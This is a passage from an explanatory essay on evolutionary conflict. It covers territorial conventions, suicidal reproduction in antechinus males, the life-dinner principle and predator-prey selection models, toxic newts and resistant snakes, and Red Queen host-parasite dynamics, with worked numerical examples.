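Grafen's argument applies only if territories last for some time, animals need a territory to reproduce, and vacancies are rare. Speckled wood butterflies, which hold patches of sunlight on the forest floor, fit none of these conditions well, because the patches soon disappear, new ones form, and the butterflies probably do some of their mating elsewhere. Respect for ownership may therefore be stable among them. Male lions respect each other's claims to females in heat, and each dispute is over only one of the many matings a lion may have. Grafen concluded that ownership can settle only fights whose outcome is not very important to the animals.

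Otherwise the result is what he called the "desperado effect", which he applied to any rule that leaves some individuals on the losing side for life. A rule that the larger adult always wins has this problem because the smallest adults will never grow larger. A rule that the older animal wins does not have it, because a young animal that avoids injury will eventually benefit. A rule favouring the young fails because old animals would have nothing to lose by fighting.

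Owners win most observed encounters, which seems to contradict Grafen. He replies that many intruders approach only to find out whether a territory is empty or how strong its owner is, and then leave. An observer may record many such retreats for every serious fight, even though the serious fights decide who holds the territories. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to follow individual intruders over time and see whether they eventually fight a weaker owner.

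A model by Mesterton-Gibbons gives some support to the idea that future prospects matter. In it, each animal must own a site by the end of the season to breed, and the loser of a serious fight can no longer breed. There are more sites than animals, but an animal may fail to find an empty one or die before it does. Fighting in every encounter is the only ESS when survival is low enough, but a convention is stable when survival is higher. The Mexican spider *Oecobius civitas* seems to reverse the usual convention. When an intruder enters its hiding place, the owner leaves and looks for another.

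Fighting may limit itself in a way that Grafen's argument omits. Each intruder that dies leaves fewer animals searching for territories, which improves the survivors' chances of finding a vacancy. Once survivors are as likely to find a vacancy as to win a fight, further attacks are not worthwhile. A population could therefore settle at a mixture of fighting and searching.

### Marsupials that die after mating

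In the antechinus, a mouse-sized Australian marsupial, every male dies after his first mating season. Biologists call breeding only once semelparity. According to *Evidence for adaptive explanations of semelparity in animals* (Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez, 2026), the males mate at about 11 months old, over a few days, and die within two or three weeks. They barely eat or sleep during this period, and a single copulation lasts 12 to 14 hours. Rising stress hormones shut down the immune system and break down muscle and other tissue, and the males die of bleeding and infection. Males of two related genera, *Phascogale* and *Dasykaluta*, do the same.

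Exhaustion alone does not explain the males' deaths, because all intact males die, however much they have mated, while castrated males survive. Testosterone sets off the process when males mature. In antechinus and phascogales, the testes stop making sperm about a month before mating begins, so a male is committed to a single breeding season before he mates.

Few of these males die in fights. Females mate with several males, whose sperm then compete inside them. This sperm competition favours males that produce more sperm, copulate for longer and block later rivals. *Sperm competition drives the evolution of suicidal reproduction in mammals* (Fisher, Dickman and colleagues, 2013) compared 52 species of insect-eating marsupials to test whether sperm competition could explain the deaths. Fewer males survived after mating in species with larger testes and longer copulations, both signs of intense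 sperm competition.

They also found why the competition is so intense. Where insect numbers peak predictably each year, females have shorter breeding seasons and wean their young at the peak. When all the females are fertile within a few days, males have to compete for them at the same time, and a male who holds back must wait almost a year for another chance.

The condition for a fight to the death can be adapted to a male's choice between using up everything in one season and holding back. Suppose he would father 8 young this season by using up everything, or 5 by holding back. If holding back gives him a 30 per cent chance of living to the next season, when he would father 8, he can expect 5 + 0.3 × 8 = 7.4 young in total, so using up everything is better. With a 50 per cent chance of survival, he could expect 5 + 0.5 × 8 = 9, and holding back would be better.

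An older explanation is that the males die to leave more food for their young. But females mate with several males, so the food a dying male leaves would also feed his rivals' young, while a male who survived could breed again. National Geographic reports that Fisher finds the explanation less plausible partly because males usually live outside the females' home ranges and so would not compete with their own young for food. That argument is weak, because the 2026 review describes the sexes as sharing home ranges and nests.

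Another explanation is that males already had a slim chance of survival before they evolved to compete to the death. In 1979 Richard Braithwaite and Tony Lee proposed that males had little to lose from such competition, because females can raise only one litter a year and few males would live to a second season anyway. National Geographic (2013) quotes Young, a researcher at the University of California, Davis, who also thought that low survival may have come first.

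Fisher and Salguero-Gómez reject the idea that the environment kills males in particular. Female antechinuses live in the same places and can survive for two years and breed twice. This shows that a male could live to a second season, but not how often he would if he competed less. In the example above, the better choice depends on whether his chance of surviving is above or below 37.5 per cent.

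The comparison between species is also mostly correlational, and large testes might be a consequence of breeding only once rather than a cause. Experiments on brown antechinuses provide some of the missing evidence. Females that mated with several males had higher lifetime reproductive success, because the males with the most competitive sperm also fathered the young that survived best. Females therefore benefit from continued sperm competition. Males die before their young are born and never care for them, so their deaths may reduce the next generation very little.

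Male redback spiders make a similar sacrifice. During mating, a male flips himself into the female's mouth. If she eats him, he transfers sperm for longer, and she is less likely to mate again. Some researchers have suggested that males do this because a small male is unlikely to survive the search for another female. Fromhage, Elgar and Schneider showed that selection can favour the sacrifice even without this risk, if it lets the male father enough offspring.

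Few animal species breed once and then die, and rivalry is not the usual explanation for those that do. Fisher and Salguero-Gómez estimate that about 5,000 of a million known animal species breed this way, and they count only 30 named species in which males alone die after breeding. In Pacific salmon both sexes die, and the evidence suggests the main reason is a migration so hard that few could repeat it, although males also fight over females. Researchers have proposed explanations for roughly 1,020 species, and for 96 per cent of these the explanation involves a high risk of death after breeding. That figure depends heavily on one untested hypothesis about some 930 species of octopus, squid and cuttlefish. Without them, the share is 54 per cent (47 of 87 species).

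## Predators against prey

Unlike two stags fighting over a harem, a fox and the rabbit it chases have unequal stakes, because the fox risks a meal and the rabbit risks its life. Dawkins and Krebs based the life–dinner principle on this difference, which they thought would put prey ahead in the arms race. They illustrated it with a line adapted from Aesop about why rabbits are faster than foxes, which is reproduced in Wiktionary's *life-dinner principle*.

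Richard Dawkins and John Krebs proposed the life-dinner principle in 1979. A mutation that makes rabbits slower gets its carriers killed, so they have no more young, whereas foxes with a similar mutation miss some meals but may breed before they starve. Genes for slowness should therefore last longer among foxes, so rabbits should evolve more quickly and stay ahead. Biologists still cite the principle to explain why so many hunts fail.

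### Rare enemies

Dawkins himself made the main counter-argument in 1982 with the rare-enemy principle, the claim that a rare enemy exerts weak selection on its victims, which may then fail to evolve defences. Suppose hawks kill 1 in 1,000 finches each year, and a finch could halve its risk by watching the sky more, but would then raise 1 per cent fewer young. Watchfulness would save 1 finch in 2,000, which is much too few to make up for the lost young. Being caught is just as fatal when hawks are common, but if they killed 1 finch in 10, watchfulness would save 1 in 20 and would probably spread.

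The life–dinner principle compares what each animal loses in one chase. The rare-enemy principle also considers how many chases each animal is in. If there are 100 rabbits for every fox, and each fox attacks 100 times a year, the average rabbit faces one attack a year. The fox loses little in each failed attack, but it is in 100 times as many chases as the average rabbit.

### When better prey do not select for better predators

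Both principles assume that an improvement on one side selects for an improvement on the other. The ecologist Peter Abrams challenged this in a 1986 paper subtitled "the failure of the arms-race analogy", arguing that greater investment by one side need not select for greater investment by the other.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A fox catches 20 rabbits a month. Extra muscle would raise its catch by 10 per cent, or 2 rabbits, and would use the food from 1.5 rabbits, so it is worth growing. Then the rabbits evolve better defences, and a fox with the same muscle catches only 10. Extra muscle would still raise the catch by 10 per cent, but that is now 1 rabbit, and the muscle would still use the food from 1.5, so selection favours foxes with less muscle.

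The result depends on how the foxes' muscle and the rabbits' defence combine. If the rabbits' new speed turned many easy catches into near misses, a little more muscle might bring in 3 extra rabbits instead of 1, and foxes would evolve to be stronger.

Changes in population size can also break the link. McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), summarising Abrams in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, note that better-defended prey may become more common, so that predators meet them more often. If a fox catches 25 per cent of the rabbits it meets instead of 50 per cent, but meets twice as many, it eats as well as before. Conversely, predators that hunt better may eat so many prey that they run short of food and become rare, which weakens selection on the prey to escape them.

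### Adding up the deaths

McLean and colleagues accepted that a rabbit loses more than a fox in a single chase, and asked whether this makes selection stronger on rabbits. In their first model, the numbers of prey (Nx) and predators (Ny) are fixed because a young animal replaces each one that dies. An animal's reproduction is proportional to its lifespan. Each predator attacks prey at random at rate a, and a fraction p of attacks succeed.

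Each prey animal therefore faces a·Ny/Nx attacks per unit of time. If μx is the rate at which prey die from all other causes, then:

prey death rate = μx + a·p·Ny/Nx

A predator catches prey at a rate of a·p, and the less it catches, the likelier it is to starve. With μy as the rate of predator deaths from other causes, and b as a measure of how badly hunger affects predators:

predator death rate = μy + b/(a·p)

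In line with the life–dinner principle, one failed attack barely changes a predator's risk of death, but a predator that catches half as much prey is twice as likely to starve.

McLean and colleagues measured selection as the proportional gain in lifespan from a small favourable change in p, which means a fall for prey and a rise for predators:

selection on prey = a·Ny / (μx·Nx + a·p·Ny)

selection on predators = b / (b·p + μy·a·p²)

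Selection is stronger on prey when:

b < (a·p)² · (Ny/Nx) · (μy/μx)

Multiplying both measures of selection by p turns the measure for prey into the share of prey deaths that this predator causes, and the measure for predators into the share of predator deaths that starvation causes. Selection is stronger on the species with the larger share.

For example, suppose each predator attacks 100 times a year, other causes kill prey at a rate of 0.4 a year and predators at a rate of 0.1 a year, and b is 5.

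| Prey per predator | Attacks that succeed | Prey deaths due to the predator | Predator deaths due to starvation | Stronger selection on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 67% | 38% | Prey |
| 100 | 50% | 56% | 50% | Prey |
| 200 | 50% | 38% | 50% | Predators |
| 100 | 25% | 38% | 67% | Predators |

Doubling the number of prey halves the attacks on each of them, which is enough here to make selection stronger on the predators. The life–dinner principle affects this result through b. If b were 1, predators could go hungry for longer without dying, and selection would be stronger on the prey in all four rows.

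Prey usually outnumber their predators, often by a lot, so McLean and colleagues concluded that the life–dinner principle is a poor general rule. Whatever the other values are, selection is stronger on the predators once there are enough prey per predator. They also cite research on food webs in which traits for finding and catching food typically evolve much faster than traits that protect animals from being eaten.

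If nothing else killed either species, every prey animal would die from predation and every predator from starvation. Each cause would account for 100 per cent of deaths in its species, so selection would be equally strong on both sides, whatever the value of b. Other kinds of predator count as other causes of death if escaping them takes a different skill, so prey with many different enemies may respond only weakly to each one.

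### A race in running speed

The first model gives the strength of selection but not what evolves. In their second model, McLean and colleagues used running speed as the trait. Speeds in each species vary around an average with a standard deviation of 1, and the faster animal wins every chase. If the two averages are equal, half of attacks succeed.

When the averages are equal, raising the predators' average speed by 0.1 increases their success rate by 2.8 percentage points. When predators are already ahead by 2, they succeed in 92 per cent of attacks, and another 0.1 adds 1 percentage point. When they are ahead by 4, it adds only 0.05 percentage points. The same increase in the prey's speed would lower the success rate by about the same amounts. A large gap therefore weakens selection for speed in both species, including the slower one, since a slightly faster rabbit gains almost nothing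 if every fox can still outrun it.

In the simulations, the gap between predators and prey often settled at a fixed size instead of widening as the leading species pulled further ahead. As predators pull ahead, they starve less and cause a larger share of prey deaths, so selection on prey becomes stronger relative to selection on predators. The opposite happens as prey pull ahead. The gap stops changing when both species evolve at the same pace. Both may keep evolving higher speeds, but predators succeed in the same share of attacks as before.

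Predators ended up ahead when prey greatly outnumbered them; otherwise prey did. Predators that were more sensitive to hunger needed fewer prey per predator to take the lead. McLean and colleagues found many cases in which nearly every attack succeeded, but none in which nearly every attack failed.

The figures in the table help to explain this. If equal selection makes both species evolve at the same pace, the success rate settles where the two sides of the inequality are equal:

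p = √(b · (Nx/Ny) · (μx/μy)) / a

This gives a success rate of 22 per cent with 25 prey per predator, 45 per cent with 100, and 89 per cent with 400. At 500 or more, selection remains stronger on the predators until every attack succeeds. The success rate falls much more slowly than the number of prey per predator and never reaches zero, because predators that rarely catch anything are under intense selection to improve. If predators are rare, selection on the prey may be weak even when few prey escape an attack.

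Prey that breed sooner than their predators might evolve faster under equal selection, which would lower these figures. But McLean and colleagues found that the species with the shorter generation time was not always ahead.

Their models leave out several things that could matter. Speed has no downside, so a predator is never better off with less muscle, as it is in the example based on Abrams's argument. The numbers of predators and prey never change. Predators attack at random, although real ones often pick out young, sick or old animals. The models also leave out the possibility that a predator that keeps failing will attack more often, which would affect the prey in the same way as having more predators.

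### Escaping by taking risks

The life–dinner principle is mainly supposed to explain why predators have low success rates. *The dicey dinner dilemma* (Humphreys and Ruxton, 2020) models an alternative explanation that does not require prey to be under stronger selection than predators. During a long chase, the prey may do something dangerous that the predator must copy to have any chance of a kill. The prey has more reason to take the risk, so the predator may give up.

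Suppose a goat on level ground has a 40 per cent chance of being caught by a leopard. If the goat runs onto a cliff, a leopard that follows still has about a 40 per cent chance of a kill, but either animal has a 5 per cent chance of falling to its death. If one meal adds 1 per cent to the leopard's expected future offspring, following adds about 0.4 per cent on average, with a 5 per cent chance of dying and losing them all. The leopard should therefore stay behind, and the goat should run onto the cliff, which cuts its risk of death from 40 per cent to 5 per cent. In this example, the goat can escape by any route on which the risk of a fatal fall is between about 0.4 and 40 per cent.

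McLean and colleagues point out that large numbers of prey strengthen this effect. A predator that took a 0.4 per cent risk of death in each of 100 attacks a year would have about a 1 in 3 chance of dying in an attack within the year, while a prey animal attacked once a year would take that risk only once.

Prey can also make an attack dangerous by fighting back. *Predators risk injury too* (2016) models predators that must weigh food against the risk of injury, and suggests that this trade-off is why selection favours even small defences in prey and bulky bodies in predators.

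Humphreys and Ruxton's explanation applies only when such a dangerous option exists, but they think many kinds of animal have one. These options also make the success rate a less reliable sign of which species has evolved faster, because a leopard that turns back at the cliff fails to make a kill even if it is no slower than the goat.

### Chases on the savanna

In 2018 Alan Wilson and colleagues published measurements of two pairs of predator and prey in Botswana, lions with zebras and cheetahs with impalas. They used collars to record the wild animals' movements and tested samples of their muscle. Cheetahs and impalas were more athletic than lions and zebras. Within each pair, the predator had more powerful muscle than its prey and could speed up and slow down more sharply.

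Lions and cheetahs need to be more athletic than their prey, because a fleeing animal chooses when and where to turn and its pursuer can only react. A predator that was only as athletic as its prey would rarely catch it, so this advantage does not mean that the predators are winning. When the researchers simulated hunts, slower chases favoured the prey, because an animal running below its top speed can turn more sharply.

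*Cheetahs, Acinonyx jubatus, balance turn capacity with pace when chasing prey* reports data from loggers worn by free-ranging cheetahs, which recorded speeds of up to 18.94 metres per second and accelerations of up to 7.5 metres per second squared. The cheetahs first sprinted to close the distance, then slowed down 5 to 8 seconds before the end of the hunt so that they could follow their prey through rapid turns. How they did this depended on the prey species.

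The tightest circle an animal can run has a radius of v²/s, where v is its speed and s is the sideways acceleration its legs can produce. If s is 7.5 metres per second squared, the radius is 48 metres at a speed of 18.94 metres per second and 12 metres at half that speed. A cheetah that arrived at full speed would therefore run past an impala that turned at the last moment.

In McLean's second model the faster animal always wins, but real hunts also depend on turning and timing. Predators could therefore be more athletic than their prey and still fail in most hunts. Measuring muscle and acceleration at a single point in time can't show whether one species evolved its abilities because of the other. Comparing many populations in which the same two species live together helps show this.

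### Toxic newts and resistant snakes

Newts of the genus *Taricha*, which live along the west coast of North America, carry tetrodotoxin in their skin. This poison blocks the channels that carry sodium into nerve and muscle cells, and some newts have enough to kill 10 to 20 people. Common garter snakes eat the newts, and some snake populations have evolved sodium channels that the poison blocks less effectively.

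In *Phenotypic Mismatches Reveal Escape from Arms-Race Coevolution*, Hanifin, Brodie and Brodie (2008) compared the two species at 28 places between British Columbia and southern California. They measured the poison in the skin of 383 newts. For the snakes, they used earlier tests on 2,449 animals. Researchers had timed each snake as it crawled, injected it with poison and timed it again. Hanifin, Brodie and Brodie used the results to estimate how much poison an average adult female snake at each site could swallow before losing a given share of her speed.

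A site counted as matched if eating some of the local newts would slow such a snake to between 15 and 85 per cent of her normal speed. Below 15 per cent, the snake is paralysed or dies, and the newt escapes. Above 85 per cent, the poison has no real effect and the newt dies. If every newt's poison at a site is too weak to affect the snakes, a slightly more toxic newt is no safer than the others and a slightly more resistant snake gains nothing, so neither species exerts selection on the other through the poison. The same thing happens in the model of running speed when one species is far ahead.

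Newts were generally more toxic where snakes were more resistant, with a rank correlation of 0.71. But newts and snakes were mismatched at 10 of the 28 sites, and the snakes were ahead at all 10. At four more sites, only the most toxic newts would have slowed the local snakes, and only a little. The researchers found no site where the newts were too toxic for the snakes to eat.

At six of the mismatched sites, the newts had little or no poison, and the snakes were about as resistant as their ancestors are thought to have been. Arms races may never have started there, or the newts may have lost their poison and the snakes their resistance after a race ended. At the other four, near San Francisco Bay and in the central Sierra Nevada, the newts were moderately to highly toxic, but the snakes were the most resistant known. Both species seem to have escalated until the snakes evolved more resistance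 than any local newt could overcome.

Hanifin and colleagues suggest that snakes can escape the arms race because resistance to the newts' toxin takes few genetic changes. In snakes from Willow Creek, one of the four highly escalated sites, extreme resistance comes from a single amino acid substitution. A mutation like this could spread quickly and, in one step, give the snakes much more resistance than they need to eat the local newts.

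It is less clear what limits the newts' toxicity. *Immune snakes outrun toxic newts in evolutionary arms races* (Yong 2008) reports that a newt could not physically hold enough poison to stop the most resistant snakes. Hanifin and colleagues doubt that such a limit explains the mismatches, since newts at Benton, Oregon, are extremely toxic. Yong also writes that newts at the mismatched sites are still under strong pressure to become more lethal. That pressure favors only a mutation large enough to make the newt dangerous again, because a newt with a little more poison would still be eaten.

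Some of the mismatches may be less complete than they look. The researchers sampled as few as two newts at some sites, so they could have missed rare, very toxic ones. Their calculations also use adult female snakes, which are the largest and the most likely to eat newts, but the same dose affects a small snake more.

Hanifin and colleagues note that the snakes' lead appears to contradict the life–dinner principle. However, the principle assumes that a predator survives its failures, and a snake that eats a newt risks its life. Two of the three researchers had argued in 1999 that predators and prey are unlikely to evolve in response to each other unless the prey are dangerous. The newts are therefore a good case for finding an arms race but a poor test of the principle.

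### How rarely both sides have been shown to respond

Matching weapons suggest an arms race, but they can also arise in other ways. Hague, Stokes and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The geographic mosaic of arms race coevolution*, using 169 snakes and 138 newts from nine sites in Washington and Oregon. If populations differ only because they have long been separated, their weapons should differ about as much as the rest of their genes do. Snake resistance did not follow this pattern, because it had adapted to the poison of the local newts. But genetic differences between newt populations predicted the newts' poison better than the local environment or the snakes' resistance did.

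The evidence that snakes have evolved in response to newts is therefore stronger than the evidence that newts have evolved in response to snakes, though an arms race requires both.

To show that two wild species are driving each other's evolution, biologists have to measure how a trait affects reproduction in both species and show that the interaction between them is the cause. Jeremy Yoder calls this one of the rarest results in the study of how species interact in his 2025 preprint, *Don't ask "when is it coevolution?" — ask "how?"*. Even textbook examples, such as shelled molluscs and the animals that eat them, lack such measurements. Monarch caterpillars feed on milkweed, which defends itself with poisons. Researchers measured selection on the plant's poisons in 2005, but did not measure selection on the monarchs' ability to cope with them until 2021.

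Laboratory experiments have done better, because researchers can follow both species for many generations. They have watched bacteria and the viruses that infect them adapt to each other, as well as single-celled predators and the bacteria they eat. Yoder does not conclude that arms races are rare in nature. Selection is hard to measure in one wild population and harder in two, so the shortage of results reflects that difficulty more than how often species drive each other's evolution.

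### Why neither side puts everything into the race

A rabbit that used all its food to grow running muscle might never be caught, but it would have no young. *Evolutionary Diversification of Prey and Predator Species Facilitated by Asymmetric Interactions* (Zu, Wang and Huang, 2016) models trade-offs of this kind, in which prey with better defences grow in number more slowly and predators with better weapons die sooner. Prey stop evolving better defences when a little more defence would slow their growth by as much as it reduced deaths from predators. Here too, prey evolve weak defences when predators are rare, because extra defence then prevents fewer deaths.

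Depending on how steeply the costs and benefits rise, both species may settle at a stable level of investment, or their traits and numbers may cycle, as can also happen with parasites and hosts. One species can also split into two types. In one version, the predators split, and further evolution drove the more heavily armed type extinct.

A simpler calculation shows how much a prey animal should invest. Suppose it puts a share x of its resources into defence and the rest into young. Other causes kill it at a rate μ, and predators would kill it at a rate h if it had no defence. If putting half of its resources into defence cuts the risk from predators to a quarter, and other shares follow the same rule, then:

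lifetime young ∝ (1 − x) / (μ + h·(1 − x)²)

This is largest when the predators' killing rate has fallen to the rate of deaths from other causes, which happens at:

x = 1 − √(μ/h)

A prey animal does best to put half its resources into defence if predators would kill undefended animals four times as fast as all other causes of death combined. The best share reaches 90 per cent only if predators would kill them 100 times as fast, and it is zero if predators would kill them no faster than the other causes do. The exact figures depend on how well defence works, but the best share is always below 100 per cent, because an animal that put everything into defence would leave no young.

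This calculation assumes that an animal's risk depends only on its own defence. In a herd, it also depends on the defences of the others. Suppose wolves kill 10 of every 100 deer each year, however fast the deer run. A deer that becomes faster than the rest is more likely to survive because the wolves kill another deer instead. If all the deer become faster, the wolves still kill 10 of every 100, and each deer has fewer fawns because it has invested in speed. The herd would do best if no deer made this investment, just as a forest would do best if no tree grew a trunk.

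A race among prey to be better defended than one another can go much further than a race against the predator alone. Suppose each deer's risk depends on how its defence compares with the herd's average, under the same rule as before. If wolves cause more than half of all deaths, a deer does better by investing more than the others, whatever share the others invest, so no level of investment is stable.

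However, the wolves depend on the deer for food. As the deer put more into running, they raise fewer fawns, until the herd can no longer replace 10 deer in every 100 each year. The wolves then go hungry and their numbers fall. Once wolves cause less than half of the deer deaths, a deer that puts slightly less into running than the others leaves more young, so the race stops while the deer are still breeding.

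## The Red Queen: constant change without lasting gain

An arms race can continue without escalating. Hosts and their parasites can keep evolving against each other for thousands of generations while both stay about as well off as before. Biologists call this Red Queen dynamics, continual evolution by interacting species that gives neither a lasting advantage. The name comes from a character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run as fast as she can to stay in one place. The evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen used the character in 1973 to explain a pattern in the fossil record, and geneticists later used the name for something rather different.

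### Van Valen's law

Van Valen's data on the lifespans of 25,000 groups of organisms showed no link between how long a group had existed and its risk of extinction, although he had expected the risk to rise with age. Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution* gives his figures for extinct families of brachiopods, shelled sea animals that look like clams. Of these, 180 lasted at least 10 million years, but only 4 lasted more than 250 million. At a constant risk, these counts imply that about half of the remaining families disappeared every 44 million years. The counts in between also lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, as expected if the risk is constant.

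He called this the law of constant extinction. In *Taxonomic Survivorship Curves* (1979), he stated more carefully that among groups with similar ecology, the risk of extinction is the same at every age but differs from one kind of organism to another.

The result is odd if evolution makes species better adapted, since older lineages have had longer to improve. Van Valen answered that a species' surroundings consist largely of other species, which are improving too. Resources are limited, so what one species gains the others lose, and evolution is a zero-sum game. He later measured these gains and losses in "expansive energy", the energy organisms use to grow and reproduce.

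Suppose four species share 100 units of energy equally. One evolves a better way of feeding and takes 31 units, so the other three drop to 23 each. They adapt in turn and win their share back, and then another species moves ahead. Over many rounds, each species averages 25 units. Each also goes through bad spells in which it might die out, and surviving earlier ones does not protect it from the next.

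In Van Valen's game, unlike in the height race among trees, the total resources stay constant and only their division among species changes, so species could keep displacing each other without ever spending more on competition.

### What later fossil work changed

Extinction rates have varied widely over time. In *Global extinction events and persistent age-dependency in sharks and rays*, Kocáková, Silvestro and colleagues (2025) used more than 20,000 fossil finds to estimate extinction rates among sharks and rays over the last 145 million years. The rate peaked at 0.88 per species per million years around the time the dinosaurs died out, 44 times the background rate of 0.02. That peak alone doesn't refute Van Valen's law, which concerns a group's age rather than the date, because a catastrophe could kill old and young species in equal proportion.

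But age mattered too. Young shark and ray species, especially those less than 4 million years old, were more likely to go extinct than older ones, whether extinction rates were low or high. Kocáková and colleagues also list mixed results from earlier studies of other groups. The risk fell with age in ammonoids, bryozoans and mammalian carnivores, but rose in trilobites, conodonts and North American mammals. In ruminants it fell with age for species but not for genera.

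Van Valen's examples were families and genera, and a family dies out only when its last species does. Suppose every species has a 10 per cent chance of extinction in some period, whatever its age. A new family with one species then has a 10 per cent chance of disappearing, while one that has grown to three species has a 0.1 per cent chance. If species had a constant risk, families should become safer as they aged, so a straight survivorship line for families is poor evidence that the risk is constant for species.

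Saulsbury and colleagues proposed an explanation for the vulnerability of young species that does not involve adaptation, according to the University of Kansas' *Scientists may have cracked the ‘aging process’ in species*. They used ecological neutral theory, in which no species is better than another and their numbers rise and fall by chance. A new species starts with few individuals, so a short run of bad luck can wipe it out. If it grows, it becomes safer, though competitors can still replace it. This model closely matched how long species of fossil zooplankton lasted. Competition for limited space can therefore produce a pattern of extinctions without an arms race.

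Other researchers have tried to separate the effects of competition and environment. Many groups spread to a single peak and then decline. Žliobaitė, Fortelius and Stenseth (2017), in *Reconciling taxon senescence with the Red Queen’s Hypothesis*, examined when genera of large mammals peaked and when they went extinct. They measured competition by the average number of genera at a site, and the environment by the average height of tooth crowns, which reflects how productive the local vegetation was.

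| Correlation between | North America | Europe | Turkana Basin, Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaks and competition | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Peaks and environment | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| Extinctions and competition | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| Extinctions and environment | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

In North America and Europe, the peaks of groups were associated with competition, while their extinctions were associated more with the environment. Žliobaitė and colleagues suggest that competitors stop a group's expansion, and that environmental changes drive it extinct once it is rare. They propose renaming Van Valen's law the "Law of Constant Peaking". The Turkana data do not separate the two causes because all the variables there correlate with one another, but that record has only six time periods.

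Digital Atlas of Ancient Life is more sceptical and argues that the physical environment drives most large-scale evolution. Lions and hyenas have lived and fought in the same parts of Africa for about 3 million years, yet neither has changed much in form or driven out the other.

### From species to genes

Van Valen was thinking of whole communities of species. Modelling so many at once is hard, so most later work has studied pairs, as Lapchin and Guillemaud (2005) explain in *Asymmetry in host and parasitoid diffuse coevolution*. In 1980 W. D. Hamilton suggested that sexual reproduction helps hosts stay ahead of their parasites. Graham Bell applied the name "Red Queen" to this idea too in 1982, according to Goodman and Ewald (2021) in *The evolution of barriers to exploitation*. For many biologists, the name now refers to genes that alternate between common and rare as hosts and parasites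 evolve.

Van Valen's claim is about how long species last, and the evidence for it comes from fossils spanning millions of years. The later claim is about how common particular genes are within a population, and biologists can test it over a few years. Because the claims are about different things, one can be wrong while the other is right.

In *Running with the Red Queen*, Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues (2014) point out that some relationships between species sustain evolution better than others. Competition was central to Van Valen's account, but arms races between competitors tend to fade as the species diverge, and selection between predators and prey is often stronger on one than the other. Parasites and hosts usually exert selection of similar strength on each other, so their relationships have become the main subject of Red Queen research.

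### How a common type becomes a target

Suppose a host species has two genotypes, A and B, and its parasite has two, a and b. Parasite a can infect only host A, and parasite b only host B. Every host meets one parasite per generation. An infected host has half as many young as a healthy one, and a parasite that lands in the wrong host dies without reproducing.

At the start, 80 per cent of hosts are A, and the two parasites are equally common. Half of each host type gets infected, so neither host type does better. But a parasite of type a is four times as likely to find a host it can infect, so type a spreads and A hosts start to suffer.

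| Generation | Hosts that are A | Parasites that are a | Hosts infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 73% | 94% | 70% |
| 4 | 43% | 98% | 43% |
| 6 | 17% | 95% | 20% |
| 8 | 7% | 28% | 69% |
| 10 | 16% | 0.3% | 84% |

By generation 6 most hosts are B, and most parasites are still a type that cannot infect them. Hosts are healthier than at any other time in the table. But the few b parasites now find a suitable host almost everywhere, and two generations later they are the majority of parasites. Type A hosts begin to recover because they have become rare.

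Neither host type is better overall. Each does well when few parasites can infect it, which happens after it has been rare for a while. The parasites lag behind because they can only respond to the current hosts, which are already changing by the time the parasites have responded. In this simple version the swings in frequency get wider each time, so one type would eventually die out by chance unless mutation or migration kept reintroducing it.

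The same process may help to explain sexual reproduction. A female who reproduces without a male can produce more offspring, but they are copies of her. If they do well, their genotype becomes common and a target for parasites. A sexual female produces offspring with new combinations of genes, some of them rare. On this theory, sexual species gain protection from parasites but reproduce more slowly in every generation, a steady disadvantage that can be large.

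### Water fleas from the mud

Water fleas of the genus *Daphnia* produce dormant eggs that sink to the bottom of a pond, where new mud buries them along with spores of *Pasteuria ramosa*, a bacterium that infects the water fleas. In *Host–parasite 'Red Queen' dynamics archived in pond sediment*, Decaestecker and colleagues (2007) hatched eggs and revived spores from successive layers of mud. They exposed the water fleas from each layer to parasites from the same layer and from the layers above and below.

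If the parasites had simply become better at infecting, those from later layers should have infected water fleas of any period more successfully than earlier parasites did. If they had instead been adapting to whichever hosts were common, water fleas should have been most vulnerable to parasites from their own time, because earlier parasites would have adapted to hosts that had since become rare, and later ones to hosts that were not yet common.

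The results matched the second prediction. The parasites adapted to their hosts within a few years, and a model in which rare types had the advantage reproduced the pattern. The parasites' general ability to infect changed little over the whole period.

However, the harm the parasites did to the water fleas they infected rose steadily from the time the parasite first appeared in the sediment. Parasites that did more harm also reproduced more. So one part of the relationship cycled while another escalated, and the harm to infected hosts grew even though the rate of infection stayed steady.

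### Three kinds of race

Brockhurst and colleagues distinguish three modes of Red Queen dynamics according to the genes involved and what decides whether an attack succeeds.

| | Fluctuating | Escalatory | Chase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genes behind the trait | A few genes with large effects | Many genes, or a trait that varies by degrees | Many genes, or a trait that varies by degrees |
| An attack succeeds if | the attacker matches the victim | the attacker's trait exceeds the victim's | the attacker matches the victim |
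| What happens to the genes | Variants become common and rare in turn | New variants replace old ones | New variants replace old ones |
| Example | Water fleas and bacteria | Camellias and weevils | Pines and crossbills |

The two-genotype example is a case of fluctuating selection. Because no genotype keeps its advantage, the population stays genetically varied, and the genes that spread this year may be the same ones that spread ten years ago.

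Escalatory dynamics are the arms races of the earlier sections. A weevil reaches a camellia's seeds by boring through the fruit with its snout, so the plant does better with a thicker fruit wall and the weevil with a longer snout. Each improvement adds to the last and usually increases the burden on the organism. If extreme traits become too great a burden, the race may reverse and then start again. Brockhurst and colleagues think the mismatches between newts and snakes may come from populations in which the race is reversing, but biologists have seen few clear cases of this phase.

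In chase dynamics the victim evolves to be different rather than better defended. Crossbills, for example, eat the seeds of lodgepole pines, and a bill that suits one shape of cone is less good at opening another. Trees benefit when their cones do not fit the local birds' bills, and the birds then evolve to fit those cones. Such a chase requires a trait that can change in several directions. Each round removes variety within a population, but populations in different places diverge because the chase takes a different route in each.

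Constant change therefore need not mean rising investment. A weevil needs more tissue to grow a longer snout, but a host of type B takes no more resources to build than a host of type A, and a cone of a new shape may need no more material than the old one. Hosts and parasites could replace one type with another indefinitely while their average investment stayed the same. Infection can still cause large losses. If half of all hosts are infected in every generation and infection halves their young, the population loses a quarter of its reproduction each generation. But selection does not push that loss towards all of the population's reproduction, as it can when each side must outdo the other.

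### Bacteria that escalate and then fluctuate

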